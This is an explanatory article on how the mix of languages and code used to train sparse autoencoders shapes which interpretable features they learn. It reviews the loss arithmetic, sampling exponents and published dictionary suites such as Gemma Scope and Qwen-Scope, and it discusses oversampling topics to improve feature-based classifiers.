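# Choosing the mix of languages and code for training sparse autoencoders: upsampling, separate dictionaries and fine-tuning

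## How the training mix decides which features a dictionary learns

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it turns every token into a long list of numbers called an activation. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. The usual explanation, known as superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than the list has entries, so the concepts lie along overlapping directions in the space of activations. Researchers train an SAE to try to recover those directions. The SAE learns a dictionary, which is a large set of features. Each feature is a direction with a rule for when it is active, and a few active features add up to something close to the original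 activation.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and mistakes in code. Nobody had listed these concepts beforehand; the dictionaries learned them from the model's activations on text the researchers ran through it, so the choice of text affects which features a dictionary learns. Someone who wants a dictionary to cover English, Swahili and Python will have far more of one than of another, and has to decide how much of each to use.

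### Encoder, decoder and loss

Write $\mathbf{x}$ for an activation and $F$ for the width, meaning the number of features in the dictionary. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, an encoder first computes how strongly each feature $i$ is active:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature stays off unless the activation points far enough along that feature's encoder weights. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ of the active features, each scaled by its strength, plus a constant vector $\mathbf{c}$:

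$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. Without this penalty, a dictionary much wider than the activation could reconstruct almost anything by using thousands of features at once, and no single feature would mean much.

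The training mix enters through the expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$, an average over all the training tokens. If $m_l$ is the mixture share of language $l$ (the fraction of training tokens that comes from it) and $\mathcal{L}_l$ is the average loss on that language's tokens, then

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l m_l\,\mathcal{L}_l .$$

A language that makes up 0.1% of the training mix gets a thousandth of the weight in the objective. The objective weights languages only by their share of the mix, so changing the mix is equivalent to changing these weights.

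Later designs keep this basic structure but enforce sparsity differently. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the common ones. TopK keeps the $k$ strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, below which the feature stays off. The weighting by mixture share applies to all of these designs.

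### What explained variance and L0 measure

Two numbers usually accompany a trained dictionary. L0 is the average number of features active per token, and a lower L0 is a sparser code. Explained variance (EV) is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}$$

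where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the mean activation. All three of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance. The two numbers trade off against each other, since a dictionary that may use more features per token can reconstruct more, and so an EV means little without the L0 beside it.

A gap in EV between English and Swahili does not reliably measure how well a dictionary covers Swahili, because EV divides the error by the variance of the activations, which differs between languages. Suppose a dictionary leaves a mean squared error of 20 in both languages, while the variance is 100 in English and 50 in Swahili. EV is then 80% in English and 60% in Swahili. EV also depends on which mean is used to compute the variance. If $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the mean over all languages pooled, the variance includes the distance between Swahili and the other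 languages, and a single feature that marks Swahili text can explain much of it. If the mean is taken over Swahili alone, a feature that has a constant activation throughout Swahili text explains none of the variance. Tokenizers also split low-resource languages into shorter fragments, so the activations being compared represent different kinds of units.

Raw loss has the same problem when language models are compared across languages. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measures each language's loss relative to a baseline model that predicts tokens only from their frequency in that language. EV has no such standard correction, so the sound comparison is between different dictionaries on the same evaluation text at matched L0.

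Explained variance (EV) measures only how well a dictionary reconstructs its data. Shi and colleagues review a test on synthetic data with 3,200 known true directions. When all features were equally frequent, dictionaries of two common designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match among the learned ones. So a mix that raises EV on Swahili may not have produced better Swahili features.

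### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when one concept is divided among several narrower features, typically as a dictionary's width grows relative to the variety of its training data. The Claude dictionary with 1 million features had a single "San Francisco" feature, while the one with 4 million had two and the one with 34 million had eleven. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting in terms of sets. If $\theta$ is the set of inputs on which the broad feature fires, and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ are the corresponding sets for the narrower features, then $\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r$, and the narrower sets barely overlap.

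Splitting can be harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for the upper-case letter, and both were easy to identify. But features can also split without reflecting any structure in the model. Shi and colleagues describe a case with data from two clusters, where a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two. If the training text is narrow, a wide dictionary's spare features can represent ever finer slices of the same material.

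Feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on cases that a more specific feature covers, is more troublesome. In a dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-2B model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fired on tokens starting with "S" and scored well as a classifier, but did not fire on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction contained a component of "starts with S".

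The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement, as a small construction in the survey by Shi and colleagues makes plain. Let $\mathbf{w}_1$ be the direction of the general concept and $\mathbf{w}_2$ that of the specific one, at right angles to each other and of length 1, and let the specific concept occur only where the general one does. A faithful dictionary switches on two features whenever both concepts are present. Now subtract $\delta\mathbf{w}_2$ from the general feature's encoder and add $\delta\mathbf{w}_1$ to the specific feature's decoder. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1 the reconstruction remains perfect, while the expected activity falls to

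$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10},$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both concepts are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the general one is. At $\delta = 1$ the general feature never fires alongside the specific one. Shi and colleagues caution that this covers one family of solutions and does not prove that the best dictionary always absorbs. Chanin and colleagues did find absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds of them, though the tests concerned the first letters of English-alphabet tokens and not features in different languages.

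In a multilingual mix, the general concept could be "past tense" and the specific one "past tense in Spanish". The saving from absorption is then proportional to $p_{11}$, which is Spanish's share of the mix multiplied by the frequency of the past tense within Spanish. A larger share makes the dictionary more likely to learn a Spanish past-tense feature, but it also increases the training pressure for the general feature not to fire on Spanish. Upsampling a language could therefore improve the dictionary's coverage of it while making the shared features less reliable in that language.

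### Four strategies

The simplest strategy is proportional sampling, which draws each language in proportion to the text available in it. It wastes no text, but languages with little text make up only a tiny share of the training mix.

Upsampling gives a scarce language more than its proportional share of the training mix, either by adding new text or by repeating existing text, though repetition has limits. At its extreme, upsampling gives every language an equal share. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) describes dictionaries trained on 2.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia split evenly among 21 languages, or about 100 million tokens per language, and English-only dictionaries trained on the same number of tokens with the same settings.

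One can also train a separate dictionary for each language or domain, so that languages don't compete for features. But someone then has to match the features across dictionaries. The feature for a bridge, for example, has a different index and a slightly different direction in the English dictionary than in the Swahili one.

The last option is to adapt an existing dictionary. Fine-tuning continues its training on new text. If that text is all Swahili, the weights $m_l$ become 1 for Swahili and 0 for everything else, and nothing in the loss preserves the old features. The dictionary may then perform worse on the old data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A residual dictionary avoids this by freezing the first dictionary, training a second, smaller one on the first one's error $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and adding the two reconstructions together.

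### Setting shares with an exponent

Between proportional and equal shares lies a continuum, and multilingual research has a standard dial for it. Zanon Boito, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *mHuBERT-147*, a speech model for 147 languages, state the rule as

$$P_l \propto \left(\frac{n_l}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $n_l$ is the amount of data in language $l$, $N$ is the total, and $P_l$ is the probability of drawing from that language. The exponent $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the rule is proportional sampling. At $\alpha = 0$ every term equals 1 and the shares are uniform, as *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), on speech recognition for over 1,600 languages, spells out. Some papers write the exponent as $1/\tau$ and call $\tau$ the temperature, among them *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), so that a temperature of 3.33 is an exponent of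 0.3.

If three languages make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the text and $\alpha = 0.3$, the terms are $0.9^{0.3} \approx 0.969$, $0.09^{0.3} \approx 0.486$ and $0.01^{0.3} \approx 0.251$. Dividing each by their sum, about 1.706, gives shares of about 57%, 28% and 15%. Other exponents give the following shares.

| Share of the available text | α = 1 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.3 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 57% | 33% |
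| 9% | 9% | 16% | 28% | 33% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 15% | 33% |

With an exponent of 0.3, the largest language loses a little over a third of its share, and the smallest language's share grows almost fifteenfold. The same rule applies to code if each programming language is treated as another language. Zanon Boito and colleagues also apply a second exponent to the sources within each language. Two exponents could similarly be used to set the balance between prose and code first, and then the balance among languages.

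Recent text models still use the exponent 0.3. Dag and colleagues (October 2026) sampled with it for mixtures of 12, 50 and 200 languages, and *Latent Core Tokenizer* (2026) reports the same value for English and 103 other languages. Dag and colleagues cite earlier work, including *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), which introduced the model XLM-R and described the trade-off between languages with much text and languages with little. A language's share also depends on which other languages are in the mixture. In the mixtures of Dag and colleagues, English fell from 19% of the tokens to 10% and then to under 6% as the number of languages grew.

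Whether an exponent of 0.3 is right depends on whom the model is for. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) compares exponents of about 0.7 and 0.3 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The lower exponent cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 3.55 to 3.22 in the low-resource category, but raised it from 7.47 to 8.42 in one of the high-resource languages. The team cared more about the high-resource result and decided against upsampling. The *Omnilingual ASR* team, which aimed to support scarce languages, got its best results for them with uniform sampling. Both teams were training the models themselves, whereas an SAE is trained on the activations of a finished model, so a good exponent for pretraining is at most a sensible first guess for a dictionary.

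### How rare a feature can be

Templeton and colleagues studied what determines whether a concept gets its own feature. They chose 100 to 200 concepts with fairly unambiguous one-word names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, they counted how often the word appeared in a stand-in for the SAE's training text and checked whether the dictionary had a feature for it. Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned elements did not.

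Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept became more than 50% likely to have a feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The researchers counted a feature as live if it fired at least once in 10 million tokens, and the 34-million-feature dictionary had only about 12 million live features. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features, the curves relating a concept's frequency to its chance of having a feature roughly coincided for the three dictionaries. They concluded that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features.

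A rough argument from the loss may explain why the threshold falls as one over the width. Suppose a concept is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens and, when present, contributes a vector of squared length $a^2$ to the activation. If the dictionary has no feature for it, the expected reconstruction error rises by about $p\,a^2$. A dictionary with $F$ features therefore has the lowest loss when it represents the $F$ concepts with the largest $p\,a^2$, which are the $F$ most frequent concepts if the contributions are of similar size. If frequencies also follow Zipf's law, by which the $n$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/n$, the rarest concept to get a feature has a frequency proportional to $1/F$. Templeton and colleagues speculate about this connection with Zipf's law. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, uses Zipf-like frequencies by default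 and notes that very rare features are difficult to learn while very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction loss.

Sparse autoencoders also learn rare features more slowly. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show that for an isolated feature active with probability $\rho$, averaging over the inputs multiplies the decoder's gradient by $\rho$, so the same error in a feature's direction produces a smaller correction if the feature is rarer.

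Putting the mix into this picture takes one step. Suppose a feature occurs in only one language, with mixture share $m_l$, and fires on a fraction $q$ of that language's tokens. Its frequency in the whole training set is $m_l\,q$. The rule of thumb is then that the dictionary learns the feature when

$$m_l\,q \gtrsim \frac{1}{F}.$$

For a dictionary width of 32,768, the right-hand side is about 0.003%. If a language makes up 0.1% of the mixture, a feature has to fire on about 3% of that language's tokens, or one in 33. Only features such as those for a very common grammatical particle or for the language itself fire that often. At a share of 5%, the feature only has to fire on about 0.06% of the language's tokens, or one in 1,600, which features for fairly ordinary words and topics can meet.

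For the three languages above, the rule puts the limit for the smallest at one token in about 330 under proportional sampling and one in about 4,800 with $\alpha = 0.3$. The limit for the largest language moves the other way, from one in 29,500 to one in 18,600. If the features within each language follow Zipf's law with the same constant, the number of language-only features above the limit is proportional to $m_l F$, so the languages divide the dictionary in proportion to their shares. Unless the width grows, the features that upsampling adds for one language replace the rarest features of another.

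This is an illustration, not a measured law. Templeton and colleagues varied the dictionary's width but not its training mix. Their SAE training text closely resembled the model's own training text, so they could not tell which of the two set the threshold. The distinction matters because upsampling Swahili for the SAE cannot supply concepts that the model never learned in Swahili. They also measured how often words appear, whereas the rule concerns how often a feature fires. A feature with a large contribution $a^2$ may enter the dictionary at a lower frequency, and dead features raise the threshold because $F$ should count only live features.

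The threshold also depends on the training method. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, rescaling each update by how often features are active removes the slowdown for rare features. Their system combines this kind of rescaling with a different way of inferring which features are active, and it recovered the rarest quarter of features in artificial data better than standard SAEs did. In the synthetic tests that Shi and colleagues review, conventional dictionaries trained on data with very unequal feature frequencies recovered 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The general tendency is therefore well supported, at least for standard SAEs, but the precise cut-off at $1/F$ is not.

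How often a feature occurs in the training data may affect both whether the dictionary learns it and how reliably it does so. *Position* (2025) argues that interpretability research should prioritise features that reappear when training is repeated. It reports that reproducibility depends on how much of the dictionary's capacity goes to a cluster of related features relative to the cluster's size. A language with a small share of the training mix may end up with a few features of its own that would not reappear in a second training run.

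### Features that languages share

The bleak arithmetic for scarce languages concerns features found in one language only. If a feature fires in several languages, its frequencies add up:

$$p = \sum_l m_l\,q_l$$

Suppose a feature for bridges fires on one token in 10,000 in every language. Its overall frequency is then one in 10,000 whatever the mix, which is about three times the threshold for a dictionary of width 32,768. If a feature fires at the same rate but only in a language that makes up 0.1% of the mix, its overall frequency is one in 10 million, about 1/300 of the threshold. The dictionary can therefore learn the bridge feature from English text alone, and the feature is then available on Swahili text as well.

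Models do share features across languages. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and the Golden Gate feature was the most active on average in every case. How much models share depends on their own training. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used transcoders, which are related to SAEs but reproduce the computation of a model's layers instead of their activations. Across models whose training text ranged from 20% to 90% English, the overlap between other languages' features and the English ones rose from about 77% to 84%.

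The layer a dictionary is trained on matters too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) examined dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on 15 languages. Features common to nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers, while features specific to one language were mostly in the middle and late layers. An unbalanced mix should therefore do the most harm to dictionaries for late layers.

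Feature sharing also affects the choice between one joint dictionary and separate ones. If a width of $F$ is split evenly into $L$ dictionaries, one per language, a feature found in only one language must fire on a fraction $L/F$ of that language's tokens to be learned. The requirement is the same in a joint dictionary trained on equal shares of each language, because $m_l = 1/L$. A shared feature, however, needs a frequency of only $1/F$ and takes up one place in the joint dictionary, whereas with separate dictionaries it needs $L/F$ and takes up $L$ places. By this reasoning, separate dictionaries make sense where languages or domains have little in common, or where each dictionary can have the full width $F$.

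Andrylie and colleagues found fewer language-specific features for the five languages in the Llama dictionaries' training text than for the ten other languages in their study, which seems to contradict this account. The text was 74% English, and the rest was German, Spanish, French and Italian. The researchers suggest that training on evenly distributed languages would even out the numbers. But their method counted a feature only if it fired on more than 10% of a language's tokens and less than half as often on every other language. Features for related European languages can easily fail the second condition because the languages share so much. The first condition can be met with very little training text. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features, and by the rule of thumb, a feature that fires on 10% of a language's tokens needs that language to make up less than 0.01% of the mixture. A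 few stray pages of Korean or Thai in a web corpus could supply that. Counts of such frequent features are therefore weak evidence of whether the dictionary has learned a language's thousands of rarer words and topics.

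## Sampling in proportion to supply: the openly released dictionary suites

Many researchers who work with SAEs download dictionaries trained by others. Google, Alibaba and several academic groups have released suites of them, often with several dictionaries for every layer of a model. The teams behind the main suites trained them on plain samples of a large corpus, without upsampling scarce languages. Anyone who uses these dictionaries therefore adopts proportional sampling, usually without thinking about it.

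### Training corpora

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 dictionaries on Google's open Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They used 4 billion tokens for the smallest dictionaries (about 16,000 features), 16 billion for the largest (about a million) and 8 billion for those in between. The text came from the same distribution as the pretraining text of Gemma 1, the previous generation. They describe this text as predominantly English but give no percentages for other languages or for code.

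For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They took their text from SlimPajama, a mostly English corpus, and preserved the proportions of its parts, which include web crawls, GitHub code, books, scientific papers and StackExchange posts. The main text of the paper gives neither the percentages nor the number of training tokens, but the corpus is public, so anyone can measure how much code and non-English text it contains.

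That isn't possible for the larger suites that followed. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers all five sizes of Gemma 3 and samples from that model's own pretraining distribution, but doesn't report the total number of tokens or the proportions of the mix. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) does the same for seven Qwen models, using in-house pretraining data. Alibaba Cloud's announcement puts the sample at 0.5 billion tokens, an eighth of what the first Gemma Scope used for its smallest dictionaries.

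A second group at Alibaba built Qwen3-Instruct SAE, a suite of dictionaries for the chat versions of Qwen3 (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*). They set aside 90% of a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English educational web pages, for training.

| Suite | Models | Training text | Tokens per dictionary | Widths | Shares of other languages and code |
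|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | Gemma 1 pretraining distribution | 4 to 16 billion | 16K to 1M | Not given; "predominantly English" |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama | Not in the main text | 32K, 128K | Not in the main text; corpus is public |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Gemma 3 pretraining distribution | Not given | 16K to 1M | Not given |
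| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | In-house pretraining data | 0.5 billion | 32K to 128K | Not given |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | FineWeb-Edu | Up to 9 billion | 16K, 65K | English; code not given |

None of the five papers gives the share of any language or of code in the training data. *Multilingual Steering by Design* describes most SAEs as trained on English-only data, but this is true of only the last suite in the table. The others were trained on some text in other languages, and for three of them nobody outside Google and Alibaba knows how much.

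The choice of reference mix also matters. Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope follow the model's own training mix. If the developer upsampled a scarce language for pretraining, for instance with an exponent of 0.3, that language also gets a larger share of the dictionary's training data. Llama Scope and Qwen3-Instruct SAE follow the mix of a public corpus, which may contain much more English than the text the model learned from. Gemma Scope is in between because it uses Gemma 2 activations on text that follows Gemma 1's training mix.

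### Results by type of text

The main score usually reported for these suites is delta loss, the increase in the model's next-token prediction loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces its activations at one layer. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a public page for one Gemma Scope dictionary, lists a loss of 2.94 with the original activations and 3.05 with the reconstruction, a delta loss of 0.11. Removing the activations altogether raises the loss to 12.44.

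Most teams compute this score on held-out text from the same mix they trained on, so the average weights each language by its share of the mix, just as the training loss does. Suppose Swahili makes up 0.1% of the text and the dictionary raises the loss on it by 2. That adds only 0.002 to the overall delta loss, which is easy to miss next to 0.11. A dictionary can therefore have a good overall score with almost any performance on a scarce language.

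Lieberum and colleagues also measured delta loss separately on subsets of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, using dictionaries of 65,000 features for the 2B model and 131,000 for the 9B model. The dictionaries did best on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of generated exercises, and worst on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many European languages. These are the only two subsets named in the discussion, and the results are plotted without numbers, so there is no stated figure for GitHub code.

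Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that Europarl came last because the training text was mostly English. This is plausible and fits the rule of thumb from the first section, but the test can't rule out other explanations, because delta loss depends on the text as well as on the dictionary. The mathematics exercises are formulaic, as Lieberum and colleagues note, so a model may predict them well even from a rough reconstruction. Gemma 2 may also process Europarl's languages differently, and its tokenizer may split them into shorter pieces. Isolating the effect of the mix would require training a second dictionary with more multilingual text in its data and testing it on the same Europarl passages. If the conjecture is right, the problem is probably worse for languages such as Swahili, which have far less text on the web than Europarl's languages.

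The other suites have less to offer on this point. He, Shu and colleagues tested theirs on long documents and on chat. They had trained on passages of 1,024 tokens. On documents of 8,192 tokens, the reconstruction error over the last 1,024 was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. L0 can drift because the finished dictionaries use a threshold calibrated to give 50 active features on average over the training mix. A comparison across languages would have to measure L0 again in each one. (Qwen-Scope keeps the 50 or 100 strongest features on every token, which avoids this problem.)

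To test the dictionaries on chat, they ran conversations through the chat version of Llama. Inserting one of the wide middle-layer dictionaries raised the loss by 0.090, compared with 0.162 for the base model on its own test text. They warn against treating the smaller increase as evidence of a better fit, since predictions on chat may be more robust to errors in the activations. Neither test gives separate results for each language, or for code and prose.

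*Qwen-Scope* has no reconstruction scores by language either, but it does test toxicity detection in 13 languages. For each language, it selects the features that fire more often on toxic text than on clean text. The ten best features overlapped most between European languages and much less between distant ones. Features chosen on English examples alone also detected toxicity well in many of the other languages, especially in the larger of the two models tested. This supports the point that training on one language's text can produce features that work in others. It is little evidence about coverage, because toxicity is a single broad topic and covering a scarce language takes features for thousands of narrower ones.

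Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, apply three of the suites to multilingual prompts: Gemma Scope 2, Qwen-Scope and Llama Scope. They point out that an analysis of features misses whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so the reconstructed share of the activation limits what the analysis can establish. A difference in that share between suites may not come from their training corpora, because the suites also differ in the underlying model, width, sparsity and training method, any of which could produce it.

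Qian and Scherrer don't measure that share by EV, and the suites' own papers don't agree on a formula either. Lieberum and colleagues divide the squared error by the variance around the dataset mean. He, Shu and colleagues print a formula for EV that divides it by the squared length of the activation, without subtracting a mean. The measure in *Language Defaults Before Content* has the same denominator but takes the square root first. Take activations with a mean squared length of 200 and a variance of 100, and a reconstruction with a mean squared error of 30. To a first approximation, the three scores are

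$$1-\frac{30}{100}=70\%,\qquad 1-\frac{30}{200}=85\%,\qquad 1-\sqrt{\frac{30}{200}}\approx 61\%.$$

The same reconstruction could therefore look mediocre or good depending on whose definition is used. EV by language is available only from a separate experiment with an English dictionary and seven other languages, described in a later section.

### The case for a shared, proportional dictionary

One argument for proportional sampling comes from the training loss, $\sum_l m_l\,\mathcal{L}_l$, which weights each language's loss by its share $m_l$ of the mix. If language $l$ has share $u_l$ of the text that a model's users send it, the average loss on that text is $\sum_l u_l\,\mathcal{L}_l$. Training minimises this average when $m_l = u_l$ for every language, so no other mix can give a lower average for a dictionary of the same size. A team that releases a dictionary for general use doesn't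 know what its users will study, and the model's own training mix is a reasonable guess. It is a bad guess for a group that studies Swahili, because the group's $u_l$ for Swahili is close to 1.

The computation and storage required are another reason to share a general dictionary. Training Gemma Scope took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes (some 20 million gigabytes) of activations to disk. Few academic groups could repeat this for a mix of their own. A general dictionary can serve everyone who uses the model, a much larger group than a dictionary for one language would serve.

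A shared dictionary also gives its users a common set of features. He, Shu and colleagues hope that open dictionaries will become a "common language" for the field. Neuronpedia's page for the Gemma Scope dictionary covers 16,384 numbered features that anyone can look up. If one group reports that a feature responds to insults, another group can test the same feature on its own data without first matching up two dictionaries. A group that trains a dictionary on its own mix gives up this advantage.

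This advantage is limited because a suite contains many dictionaries. Gemma Scope has over 2,000, counting all levels of sparsity, and readers can't identify a feature by its number unless they know which dictionary it belongs to. For most purposes that involve single features, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the dictionaries with 262,000 features and an L0 of 30 to 60, trained on the residual stream, which is the main activation that passes from layer to layer. Gemma Scope 2 also includes repeat runs with different random seeds for one combination of width and L0 in each of several groups of dictionaries, so users can check which features reappear when the seed changes.

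### How many features a scarce language gets

By the rule of thumb from the first section, a dictionary of width $F$ learns a feature specific to language $l$ if the feature fires on at least one in $m_l F$ of that language's tokens. The suites don't publish $m_l$, each language's share of the training mix, so the table uses three hypothetical values.

| Width | Share of 0.1% | Share of 1% | Share of 5% |
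|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 164 | 1 in 819 |
| 131,072 | 1 in 131 | 1 in 1,311 | 1 in 6,554 |
| 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,049 | 1 in 10,486 | 1 in 52,429 |

If languages divide the dictionary in proportion to their shares of the training data, a language with a 0.1% share gets about 16 features of its own in the narrowest Gemma Scope dictionaries and about 130 in those with 131,072 features. A hundred or so features might cover the language's most common function words and endings, with very few left for the rest of its vocabulary. The dictionary would have to represent anything else in that language with features shared with other languages.

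Widening the dictionary helps, but inefficiently. Going from 131,072 features to a million adds about 917,000, of which the language with a 0.1% share would get about 900 and English would get most of the rest. Lieberum and colleagues add that the extra capacity may go to splitting existing features or learning frequent combinations of them. He, Shu and colleagues did find a new feature specific to Brexit in a wider dictionary, where the closest match in the narrower ones was a general feature for historical movements. One would expect this kind of refinement from mostly English text.

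The million-feature dictionaries also cover only a few layers, and only the residual stream. Gemma Scope has them at three layers each of the 2B and 9B models, and Gemma Scope 2 has them at four layers per model. Researchers who need every layer of the 9B Gemma 2 model are limited to dictionaries with 16,384 or 131,072 features.

More tokens would not obviously lower the threshold. With a width of 131,072, a feature exactly at the threshold fires about 61,000 times in 8 billion tokens and about 3,800 times in Qwen-Scope's 0.5 billion, which suggests that width is the tighter limit. The smaller sample may still be less varied, since a language with a 0.1% share has only 500,000 tokens in it, roughly the length of a few novels.

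For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues also added a penalty on features that fire very often, and they report that an aggressive version of it eliminates every feature with a frequency above 10%. Frequency is measured over the training mix, so in a mostly English mix, a feature that fires on nearly all English tokens would far exceed the limit, while one that fires on nearly all Swahili tokens would be well below it. The dictionary can therefore have a feature that marks Swahili text and none that marks English, even if the model represents both. Reusing this recipe with an upsampled mix would probably have the same effect on any language whose share goes well above 10%.

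The same arithmetic applies to code, and one developer has trained dictionaries on code alone. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model with dictionaries of 40,960 features, trained on 110 million tokens from a coding corpus. By the rule of thumb, a feature has to appear about once in 41,000 tokens of code for these dictionaries to learn it. In a general dictionary of 131,072 features with a code share of 5%, it would have to appear about once in 6,600. The specialised dictionary should therefore learn code features that are six times rarer, with less than a third of the width. One drawback, according to the release notes, is that an earlier version, after 50 million tokens, reconstructed the model's "thinking" text better than the final one.

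## Oversampling a topic and repeating scarce text

Even a very wide dictionary can have few features specific to a subject that matters to its users. Researchers at Anthropic searched their largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which has 34 million features, for features specific to biological weapons. They found few, and the most relevant ones concerned dangerous or illegal items in general. They then generated synthetic text on the subject and added it to the training mix, which they call oversampling (Anthropic, *Circuits Updates*, 2024). In the resulting dictionary, the feature that best predicted harmful biology prompts was specific to the subject, as was another important feature.

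We would expect this from the rule of thumb in the first section, because extra text on a topic makes the topic's features more frequent. The alternative is to widen the dictionary until it covers everything, which the researchers suspect could take more computing power than pretraining the model did.

They ask readers to treat the post like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. They don't report how much synthetic text they added, and they don't mention a control, such as a second dictionary trained the same way without the new text. Retraining with another random seed changes some of the features anyway, so a control would show how many of the new ones came from the text. They also didn't measure how much coverage of other topics the dictionary lost, so we don't know which features the new ones replaced.

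### Classifiers built on the features

A month later, in October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested whether such features are useful (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). They trained simple classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biology, some using the dictionary's features as input and others using the model's raw activations. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test sets included other synthetic prompts and prompts written by people.

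The most interesting test set for a multilingual dictionary was one of the synthetic sets, which Bricken and colleagues converted into several languages and encodings, including Korean, Hebrew and base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. They scored the classifiers by ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier trained on features scored 0.96 and the one trained on raw activations scored 0.9, a wider gap than on the untranslated prompts. For this test, they used a dictionary labelled "90% bio mix". The label suggests that nine-tenths of the training text was about biology, but they don't explain it.

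Oversampling biology text when training the dictionary improved the classifiers on every test set except the one written by people. The added training text and the other test sets were all synthetic, so the dictionary may have partly learned how a language model writes about biology, which would help much less with prompts from real users.

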